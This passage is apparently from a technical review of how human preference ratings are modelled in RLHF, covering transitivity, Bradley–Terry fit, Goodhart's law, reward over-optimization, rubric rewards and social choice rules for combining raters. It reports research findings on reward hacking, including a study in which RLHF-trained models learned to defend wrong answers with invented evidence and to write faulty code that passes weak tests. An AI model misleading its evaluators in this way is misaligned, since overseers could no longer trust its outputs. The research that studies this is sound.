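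To tell these cases apart, researchers need the same person to judge all three pairs, and to do so repeatedly. Suppose a rater has fixed Bradley–Terry scores and picks A over B and B over C 75% of the time each, and therefore A over C 90% of the time. Three single judgments will still form a cycle in

$$0.75 \times 0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.90 \approx 11\%$$

of cases. If the rater has no preference between any of the answers, the figure is 25%. A raw count of cycles therefore means little without an estimate of how many would arise by chance.

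The usual statistical tests also assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so small datasets tend to pass. Toyoda's test instead assumes that transitivity fails and looks for evidence that it holds, which takes a lot of data when choices are close. If one answer in each pair wins exactly 55% of the observed comparisons, Toyoda's formula requires more than 420 comparisons per pair to establish transitivity among three answers at the 5% level. Toyoda tested the method only on simulated data.

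Existing feedback datasets are often unsuitable for either kind of test. The pairs that OpenAI's researchers derived from each contractor's ranking, for instance, had to be consistent, because a ranking can't contain a cycle. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, but one of their main sources infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. It counts a comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one, which also makes cycles impossible within a set of comments.

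Jahan and colleagues reported violations of transitivity for AI judges, not for people. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

Developers may also remove cycles before anyone can study them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a procedure that corrects or gives less weight to comparisons that form cycles and conflict with a reward model checked against human-verified data. This is reasonable if the cycles are noise, but if some raters really do switch between judging by accuracy and judging by length, the procedure removes the evidence. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) write that researchers rarely check the stronger form of transitivity that most paired comparison models assume, and report substantial violations in the real datasets they examined. Nobody appears to have tested whether individual raters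 have cyclical preferences among chatbot answers.

### Near-copies and larger menus

Bradley–Terry also predicts how large each majority should be, because the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Bakshi and colleagues tested this product rule using about 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 direct contests that didn't end in a tie, but their results against the same opponents implied 60.3%.

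Such differences were common among related models. The researchers estimated how much the log odds for related pairs exceeded those predicted from the models' scores, compared with unrelated pairs.

| Relationship | Multiplier on the log odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

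A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% share into 76%. The multipliers in the smaller 2025 release were also above 1, at 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Including ties lowered the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.21, so its size depends partly on how ties are treated.

The likely reason is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Thurstone's law allows for this through its correlation term, ρ. If unrelated models have a correlation of zero, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. The finding is therefore evidence against Bradley–Terry's assumption of independent noise, but not against a fixed value for each model.

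Differences between voters could also explain the pattern. Some people may like a style that both versions share, which affects how each does against other models but not how they do against each other. Bakshi and colleagues say that the Arena data can't separate this explanation from one based on what happens within a single vote. They also stress that Arena gives a model one score across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores individual answers, so the result may not carry over to reward models.

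A related assumption, *independence from irrelevant alternatives*, requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same whatever other options are available. Suppose raters choose answers A and B equally often, and a developer adds a copy of B with one word changed. The assumption implies that raters will now choose each answer a third of the time. More plausibly, they will still choose A half the time and split the rest between the two versions of B, so the odds of choosing A over the original B will rise from 1:1 to 2:1.

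Arena's votes can't test this assumption because they compare only two answers. Bakshi and colleagues instead gave AI judges three answers. Across all prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, but within individual prompts the effect was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also tested the assumption on AI judges, by replacing a third answer and checking whether the order of the other two changed. No published test appears to have used human raters of chatbot answers. Such a test would be easy to run by asking one group to rank answers A, B and C and another to rank A, B and D.

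### Why a good fit cannot prove the model

Even if human feedback passed all these tests of fit, the latent variable might not be the one the developer intended. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in language models' benchmark scores appeared to represent the models' size, not a general ability. A single factor behind human ratings could similarly be answer length.

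There might also be no latent variable. *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) proved that three different explanations of yes-or-no data are mathematically equivalent. In the first, a latent variable causes every response. In a *network* model, the responses affect each other directly. In a *common-effect* model, the responses are independent, but they jointly affect something that determines which cases the researcher sees.

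The step from a network to a latent variable is short. Code each response *x*ᵢ as +1 for yes and −1 for no. If all responses influence each other equally, the probability of a set of responses is proportional to

$$e^{\sum_i \delta_i x_i}\; e^{(cS)^2}, \qquad S=\sum_i x_i$$

where δᵢ is the tendency to say yes to question *i*, and *c* sets how strongly the responses pull each other towards agreement. The squared term links them. But a standard identity replaces it with an integral over a new variable, θ:

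$$e^{(cS)^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\theta^2}\,e^{2c\theta S}\,d\theta$$

The sum *S* is no longer squared, so for any given θ the probability is a product of one factor per response. The responses are then locally independent, and θ serves as a latent variable. The result is the Rasch model, which no number of ratings could distinguish from the network.

The common-effect explanation matters for datasets that developers have filtered. Suppose two raters each rate every answer by tossing a coin, without reading it. The developer keeps all the answers on which they agree and a third of the others. The raters now agree on 75% of the remaining answers, and their ratings correlate at 0.5. A latent variable with a loading of 0.71 for each rater would produce the same correlation.

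Psychologists have run into this problem in real data from intelligence tests. *Investigating the Structure of Intelligence Using Latent Variable and Psychometric Network Modeling* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the 15 subtests of a standard intelligence test, taken by 1,800 people in three age groups. A model with four correlated latent variables and a network model both fit adequately. The latent variables might be real abilities, but the correlations could also arise because learning one skill helps people learn others. Schmank and colleagues conclude that theory should decide between the models.

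The network had better fit statistics, but they warn against comparing these directly, since they had searched for the network in the same data they used to test its fit. *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models* reports a fairer comparison, in which a network derived from American data fit Hungarian data better than a model with one general factor. Fit can therefore be evidence against a particular latent-variable model, but it can't establish that the responses have a common cause, because a network could produce the same pattern.

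If ratings form a network, giving an answer full marks for correctness might lead the rater to score it higher for coherence. Romeijn and Williamson (2018), in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*, argue that interventions can settle questions that observational data leave open. A developer could remove the correctness question for a random half of the raters. If the ratings only reflect a latent variable, the coherence scores should stay the same. If they change, answering the correctness question affects them, and the rating form produced at least part of the original correlation between correctness and coherence.

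## What a failed measurement model means for reward models

If a lasting preference causes raters' choices, a developer can reduce random error by collecting more labels. The fitted scores then estimate a preference that would exist even if nobody had asked about it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured what extra labels are worth when this assumption holds. In place of raters they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters, so every answer had a true score, which researchers call the gold score. Smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The highest gold score they reached rose in step with

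$$\sqrt{\log M}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this quantity by only about 40%.

The formula comes from treating training as a search for the best answer among those the comparisons cover. If the scores of *n* answers follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the best score is on average at most σ√(2 log *n*) above the mean. Each tenfold increase in data therefore adds less than the one before.

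The pattern persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when the researchers added Bradley–Terry noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. So a developer can tolerate a lot of error if it is random variation around a true score. The noise in this experiment had that form, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Changing an effect without changing its cause

Training against the score is risky even if the reflective model is correct. A fever raises the reading on a thermometer, but heating the thermometer doesn't give anyone a fever. Similarly, accuracy may have caused most of the high ratings in the training data, but training rewards anything that raises the score, even if it doesn't make answers more accurate.

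*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) analyzes the same problem in hiring. A software company favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. If skill causes people to contribute, as in a reflective model, the extra contributions don't make anyone more skilled. If contributing builds skill, and is therefore a causal indicator, the company's rule produces better engineers.

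Rewarding an effect can still work if the easiest way to produce it is to change the cause. Miller and colleagues give an example where changing the cause and the effect together takes less effort than changing the effect alone, so people improve even though the rule depends only on the effect. Similarly, a language model may have to write a working program to get a high score if a broken one is hard to disguise. Medical advice may be much easier to make convincing than correct. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reliably lead to improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which, and a reward model's fit to past ratings doesn't provide that information.

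### One change under two models

Suppose a round of training makes a chatbot's answers more polished and less correct. Polish rises by 2 points and correctness falls by 0.5. One developer believes that ratings reflect correctness, plus a bias of one point for every point of polish:

$$\text{change in rating} = -0.5 + 2 = +1.5$$

The ratings went up by 1.5, but the target went down by 0.5, so the training did harm.

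Another developer defines quality as a composite, with a weight of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on polish:

$$\text{change in quality} = 0.7 \times (-0.5) + 0.3 \times 2 = +0.25$$

This is a real gain by definition, so a critic can dispute only the weights. With a weight of 0.8 on correctness, the gain and the loss would cancel, and with any higher weight the training would have made the answers worse. The ratings can't show which weights are right, but the chatbot's purpose might. A weight of 0.3 on polish may be reasonable for cover letters but reckless for advice about doses. In a weighted sum, enough polish can also make up for any loss of correctness, which many developers would reject whatever the weights.

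In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made people approve more outputs but barely increased the number that were correct. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People judged whether the outputs were correct, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program.

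| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate before RLHF | Judges' error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried on them. (Its reward also came from two simple tests, which the researchers chose to imitate human judges.)

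These results wouldn't count as an improvement even if the ratings were treated as a composite, because Wen and colleagues asked people only about correctness and paid them more for judging it accurately. A developer could still define quality as the approval of people who have three minutes to decide, but would then have to count a more convincing wrong answer as a better one.

### Scores that depend on the rating form

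A reward model can also learn features of the elicitation. In the earlier example of two answers about a sprained ankle, asking raters which answer was shorter, just before their overall choice, reduced the more accurate answer's advantage from 1.1 to 0. The penalized objective that developers use in RLHF carries this change into the chatbot's behavior. The language model that best satisfies it has

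$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by *e* to the power (*r*_A − *r*_B)/β. If β is 0.5, labels from the original form multiply those odds by about 9. Labels from the form with the extra question leave them where they were. The chatbot's users never see either form, but they get different answers depending on which one the raters filled in.

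Collecting more labels with the same form won't correct this, and neither will testing on new comparisons from that form reveal it. If raters construct their preferences, the developer has to decide under which conditions their judgments should count. Wen and colleagues made such a decision when they took the correct answers to the passage questions from people with no time limit.

### Goodhart's law

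Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it this wording.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in reward models. As in the later work by Aouad and colleagues, a large reward model supplied the labels and smaller ones learned from them. When the researchers selected answers ever more strictly by a small model's score, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For choosing the best of *n* answers, the gain in gold score followed

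$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from the starting model's usual ones. The gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, then found that it also held for *n* up to 60,000.

Ordinary random error can't explain the decline. If the measured score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal curves, then

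$$\text{expected true gain} = \text{measured gain} \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

Psychometricians call this fraction the score's reliability. If it is 0.75, a measured gain of 2 corresponds to a smaller true gain of 1.5.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, longer answers might always be better within the training data, but past some length the extra words stop helping. They also describe causal Goodhart, a version of the thermometer problem. If informativeness makes answers both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favor length, and selecting for length then produces answers that are longer but no better.

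In these experiments the labels were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup doesn't capture another source of over-optimization, the mismatch between labels and what people want. Their curve shows the harm from learning the ratings imperfectly, and a failed measurement model would add to that harm.

#### Which errors do harm

Some scoring errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so using it to select answers can't systematically make them worse.

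El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome depends heavily on how common extreme errors are. They model the measure as the goal plus an independent error. If the error follows a normal curve, the measure becomes less informative among the top scorers, but only very slowly. If extreme errors are much more common than under a normal curve, the top scores go mostly to answers with huge errors, and pushing the measure higher can reduce the goal. They estimate that, with such errors, even a measure with a 0.99 correlation to the goal can become counterproductive when someone selects less than the top 14%, and picking the best of 8,192 answers selects the top 0.01%.

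Polish may not be independent of correctness, since a chatbot can spend its words on one or the other. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal. If both follow normal curves, each extra point of measured score changes the goal by about

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. They study the case in which the goal varies more than the error, and there the goal always rises. But suppose correctness has a variance of 1, the bias toward polish has a variance of 4, and the covariance is −1.5 because polish comes at the expense of correctness. The result is −0.25, so every point gained on the score costs a quarter of a point of correctness.

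A developer could detect this case before training, because the score and correctness would be negatively correlated in ordinary answers. Rare, extreme errors are harder to find in advance, since an ordinary sample may contain none.

A recent experiment closely resembles the polish example. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward and tested it on 320 questions before and after. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes, so its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Meanwhile, its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

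### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wu tested how sensitive reward models are to mislabeled data by reversing the recorded choice in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. The main measure was the reward margin, which is how much higher the model scores the chosen answer than the rejected one, on average, across test pairs. Reversing 16.3% of the choices halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters reached that point at 32.6%.

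Accuracy on the test pairs changed much less. The table shows how much accuracy the smaller model lost and how random flips should affect a pair on which raters originally split 75 to 25.

| Labels flipped | Loss of accuracy (points) | Expected split | Expected score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 70 to 30 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 65 to 35 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 60 to 40 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 50 to 50 | 0 |

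Wu emphasizes that the usual accuracy check would not detect the damage. But random flips bring every split closer to even without changing which answer leads, so a reward model that works properly should produce smaller margins and mostly keep its rankings. The smaller margins still matter because they carry less weight against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Flipping half of the labels at random removes all the information in them, so the collapse at 50% was certain in advance.

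Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Selection raised the gold score by 0.335 when the reward model was trained on clean labels, and by practically nothing when half of the labels were flipped. The top score from every reward model, including the one trained on noise, rose as the number of answers grew, which was unavoidable because adding answers can't lower the highest score. The gold score came from the reward model trained on clean labels, so the test measures agreement with that model, not with people.

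Errors that follow a pattern may do more harm than random ones. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, both reward models lost nearly all their signal. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins did much less damage. This is surprising because close pairs should contain the least information, and the experiment would be worth repeating on other datasets.

None of this shows how many human labels are wrong, and the swaps in Wu's experiment with human raters didn't change any recorded labels. A question about length also pushes many labels in one direction, so constructed preferences needn't resemble random flips. A more relevant experiment would collect labels for the same pairs on two rating forms, train a reward model on each set, and compare the resulting chatbots.

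### Remedies and what they assume

#### Repeated items and recorded conditions

Having raters judge some pairs twice is most useful if they may have lasting preferences. Detecting constructed preferences also requires varying the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that datasets include repeated pairs, varied wording, randomized presentation order, and several items per construct.

Repeats leave fewer labels for new pairs, but the loss is small if the law that Aouad and colleagues found also holds for human labels. A developer who used a tenth of 300,000 labels for repeats would then lose only about 1.5% of the improvement from growing the dataset from 600 comparisons to 300,000.

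A developer who records the conditions of each judgment can include them in the reward model as covariates. But the finished model scores answers without a rating form, so the developer must choose values for those covariates. For presentation order, the developer can set the effect to zero, but no wording of a question is neutral in the same way. In the ankle example, pooling the two forms gives the more accurate answer a score advantage of 0.51. Under a reflective model with one lasting preference, that figure mixes the preference with a bias. If the developer instead defines quality as average approval across both forms, 0.51 is correct.

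#### Attribute scores and rubrics

Developers can also replace the overall rating with separate scores for attributes or rubric criteria, and then choose the weights themselves. This treats quality as a composite. It makes the trade-off between correctness and polish explicit, provided raters or AI judges can score each attribute without a halo effect.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined three scores between 0 and 1. A language model judged each answer against a rubric written for that prompt (*s*_r) and separately gave it an overall mark (*s*_g), while programs checked exact requirements such as length limits (*s*_c). The reward was

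$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha\, s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

The method used no human preference labels. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model rates the better answer higher, the method raised one judge model's score from 66.3 to 78.1 and a newer one's from 80.0 to 85.1. Training four language models on the reward raised their average scores on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points.

These are good results, but they don't show that the weights are right. Weng and colleagues set α to 1 in the ranking tests, which gives each part a third of the total, and gradually lowered it while training the language models. On a strict reading of the composite view, the definition of quality therefore changed during training. The overall mark is meant to capture what the rubric leaves out, much like the residual ζ in a formative model.

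Defining quality as a composite doesn't prevent over-optimization, because someone still has to measure the parts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models using an AI judge to score answers against medical and science rubrics. They regularly had both this judge and a stronger one grade the same answers to separate test questions. In the medical run with their largest model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

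Both judges applied the same criteria to the test answers, so they could disagree only about whether an answer met them. The weaker judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the stronger one marked as unmet. Edwards's objection that formative models treat their indicators as free of error applies here.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a different random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, comparing all the answers to a prompt on the criteria that remain. That way, a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, no longer earns a reward every time. Averaged over the later part of training, this raised the stronger judge's score by up to 7 points on the science questions and up to 3 on the medical ones. The peak scores hardly changed, so the method mostly slows the decline.

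Dropping a criterion from a composite normally changes what the score means. Random dropping avoids this over the course of training, because every criterion counts equally often and the expected reward still favors the same answers. But near-duplicates weaken the method. If a rubric states a requirement twice and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both copies are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested dropping similar criteria together, which improved the scores further.

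#### Predicted distributions

Some recent reward models predict a range of ratings for each answer instead of a single score. This makes sense if disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) contrasts this approach with Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes one correct label.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a model that predicts a mean and a spread for each answer and is trained on the share of raters who chose each option. Pairwise choices alone don't fully determine the means and spreads because, as in Thurstone's law, they show the distance between means only relative to the spread.

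A mean and a spread also can't represent a split between people who love an answer and people who hate it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a model whose predicted distribution can have several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests a model of this kind on answers that several people had rated and finds that it predicts multiple peaks more often when the raters disagreed more. This is evidence that a reward model can learn which answers people disagree about.

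Single scores do seem to work less well on such answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models' scores correlate less with human ratings when raters disagree strongly. Part of the drop may be unavoidable, because the average of a few conflicting ratings is less reliable, so any prediction will correlate less with it.

Predicting the spread of ratings doesn't show whether it comes from different tastes or from a lack of opinions. The usual training algorithms also need one number per answer. Suppose half the raters give one answer 4 out of 4 and half give it 0, while everyone gives another answer 2. A developer who trains on the mean treats the two answers as equally good, while one who subtracts a penalty for disagreement prefers the second.

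## What a failed measurement model means for combining raters

Developers often ask several raters to judge the same answer and combine the results into one label. If the reflective model is right, every rater responds to the same quality in the answer, with some error of their own, much as several imprecise thermometers would measure the same temperature. It then doesn't matter which raters the developer hires. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes standard RLHF as treating raters as "interchangeable" in this sense.

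### Raters as interchangeable instruments

Suppose a single rater's scores have a reliability of 0.3. Then 30% of their variance comes from a quality that all raters perceive, and 70% comes from that rater's own error. Averaging *k* raters leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the error variance by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

$$\rho_k = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

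where ρ is the reliability of one rater. This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. With five raters it gives

$$\rho_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.3}{1 + 4 \times 0.3} = \frac{1.5}{2.2} \approx 0.68$$

Ten raters would bring the reliability to 0.81, and it would take 21 to reach 0.90. A developer can therefore get a reliable label from individually unreliable raters, as long as their errors are independent.

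A similar argument applies to choices. If five raters each independently pick the better answer 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. This reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, and Coyne accepts it as a defense of recording only the majority's choice on questions of fact.

Under the reflective model, better raters should also get more weight. Suppose the quality has a variance of 1, two raters have error variances of 1, and a careless third has an error variance of 4. A plain average of all three has a reliability of 0.60. Dropping the careless rater raises it to 0.67. Weighting each rater by the inverse of their error variance raises it to 0.69, because even the careless rater's scores contain some information. Outliers are suspect for the same reason. If four raters score an answer between 70 and 75 and a fifth gives it 10, the fifth is more likely to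 have misread something than to have noticed a flaw the others missed.

A bias that all raters share, such as a taste for long answers, counts as part of the 30%, so hiring more raters doesn't remove it.

### Raters as parts of the result

If a developer instead defines quality as the share of a panel that approves of an answer, each rater is part of the result. If five raters split three to two for answer A over answer B, removing one of A's supporters produces a tie, and removing two makes B the winner. Removing raters replaces one panel with another and doesn't reduce any error.

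More raters still help if the panel is meant to represent a larger group, because a bigger random sample gives a better estimate of the group's opinion. But this depends on random selection, and the sample is no longer random if a developer removes raters for being unusual.

In the reflective model, a rater's weight is an estimate of how much error they make, which data can show to be wrong, whereas in the formative model it determines how much their judgment counts. Voting theorists call a rule *anonymous* if the result stays the same when two voters swap ballots, so an anonymous rule can't weight voters unequally. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that AI developers might have reasons to give up anonymity, for instance because some raters have more experience or have influenced others. They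 leave open whether the norms of democratic voting should apply to AI feedback.

### Whether to filter out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues object to treating raters as exchangeable because unstable judgments then count as much as consistent ones. They reported that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of the majority harm labels in PluriHarms. The reflective model partly supports their objection, since under it a rater who makes more errors should get less weight.

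If inconsistent raters only add random error, removing them should make the average more precise without moving it much. But in PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave lower harm scores. The reflective model can explain some of this gap, because scores are capped at 100, so careless scores for very harmful prompts tend to be too low. The measure of inconsistency may also make strict raters look more consistent than they are. If these two effects don't explain the whole gap, the two groups disagree about what is harmful, and removing the less consistent raters favors the stricter group's view.

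Repeated judgments would help to distinguish errors from differences of opinion. If a lenient rater usually agrees with the strict raters but occasionally gives a very low score, the low scores are probably errors. If the rater gives moderately low scores every time, the rater probably holds a different view. Age, education and politics hardly predict inconsistency, which suggests that filtering out inconsistent raters won't exclude a demographic group, though it may still exclude people who hold a particular opinion.

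In the formative model, a filter determines whose judgments count. Excluding people who click without reading is easy to defend. Filtering for consistency is harder to defend, because people can read carefully and still judge differently next month. A developer could define quality as approval that people repeat when asked again, but would have to adopt that definition openly and before seeing which labels it changes. Conitzer and colleagues raise the same concern about correcting feedback for psychological effects. They ask whether the "true" values behind such corrections exist, and whether a developer could use the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

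A developer who wants to reduce noise without removing any raters can have the same raters judge each item several times and average their answers. The Spearman–Brown formula also applies to repeated judgments by one person. If a rater's single judgments have a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of 0.8, and the rater still has one vote. This requires four times as many judgments, and it works only if raters don't simply repeat the answers they remember giving.

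### Why fitting one score amounts to a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when the data leave out something that affects raters' choices, such as their identity, their mood or the instructions they were following. They call this missing information *hidden context*. They proved that fitting one Bradley–Terry score to each answer then ranks the answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that awards points by rank. With three options, each voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none.

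The proof takes only a few steps. The training loss is smallest when, for every answer *y*, the wins that the scores predict against the other answers match the wins in the data:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y - r_z)}} \;=\; \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \text{ chosen over } z)$$

The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the answer with the most wins must have the highest score. Borda points are a count of the same wins, because a voter who ranks an answer above two others gives it 2 points. The result assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each answer any score.

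Suppose 60 raters rank answer A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A.

| Answer | Borda points | Average share of wins | Fitted Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 × 2 = 120 | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40 × 1 = 40 | 20% | 0 |

B gets the highest score, and the fitted model predicts that raters will choose B over A 58% of the time, but 60% of them prefer A. If the developer removes C and refits the model, A wins by 60 to 40 and scores 0.41 higher than B.

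So the winner depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Every rater puts C directly behind B, as they might if it were a slightly worse copy of B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that near-copies are common in RLHF, because a language model often gives the same answer in different words. The number of versions in the sample can affect which answer wins. The survey describes a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, who give an answer less weight if many similar ones surround it. Their guarantee assumes that a small change to an answer has only a small effect on raters' choices, so it doesn't cover a near-copy that everyone likes slightly less.

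B's victory isn't obviously wrong, though, because forty raters put A last and none put B last. The Borda count favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this as a fault when the method overrides what a majority strongly wants, and other critics complain that it rewards bland answers.

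Developers can also change the rule without meaning to, by recording only the majority's choice for each pair before training, as many do. As the survey explains, the reward model then ranks answers by how many of these majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the *Copeland rule*. A wins both of its contests and B wins one, so A comes first. If the developer had kept all the votes, B would have come first.

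#### When the voting rule matters

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if the differences between raters are independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. The reflective model assumes roughly this, so if that model is right, it makes no difference that training amounts to a Borda count. The two rankings can differ when raters disagree about particular answers.

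Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students with low incomes. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10. The average effect is

$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = +1.2$$

but an answer without the information wins 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are, because a choice doesn't record how much the rater cares.

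### Proposals from social choice theory

*Social choice theory* is the study of how groups combine individual preferences into a decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use it to deliberately choose a rule for combining raters' judgments. In one of their proposals, a jury of raters ranks the same answers, and the developer combines the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training a reward model. In another, a model learns to predict each person's ratings from their characteristics, and the developer combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample of the public.

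An explicit rule for combining raters doesn't remove the need for judgment, because someone has to choose the rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules pick three different winners.

#### Testing rules against minimal requirements

One way to choose between rules is to decide what any acceptable rule must do. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers two requirements. *Unanimity* means that if every rater prefers A to B, A must get the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* means that if the majority choices on all pairs form a single ranking, and the reward model can represent that ranking, the model must reproduce it. The Borda count satisfies unanimity but not pairwise majority consistency, as the example with 60 and 40 raters shows.

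A real reward model calculates scores from features that many answers share, so changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others. Ge and colleagues proved that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, standard training can violate both requirements.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens with an example that needs only one rater. Call the two features accuracy and tone, and suppose the rater cares much more about tone. Answer A is far more accurate than B and has the same tone. Answer C is very slightly kinder than B and very slightly less accurate. The rater ranks A first, then C, then B. If the model has a limited total weight to divide between the features, it puts nearly all of it on accuracy, because this separates A from the other two most clearly. Getting B and C in the wrong order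 barely increases the loss, since their scores are so close. The model therefore ranks B above C, although the only rater prefers C. Disagreement among several raters limits the weights in a similar way.

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, such as when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network. For weighted sums, they showed that unanimity holds in idealized data, where comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly and every pair of answers is equally far apart. Majority consistency can fail even then. They note that many raters will rarely be unanimous, so the unanimity result matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

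Other researchers change the training method. Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule that meets both requirements, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) writes the requirements as constraints in an optimization problem, so any solution satisfies them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that ordinary RLHF does satisfy majority consistency if a single rater labels each comparison. But the recorded majority on each pair is then one person's vote, which in the example would favor B over A 40% of the time.

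#### Choosing a mixture of answers

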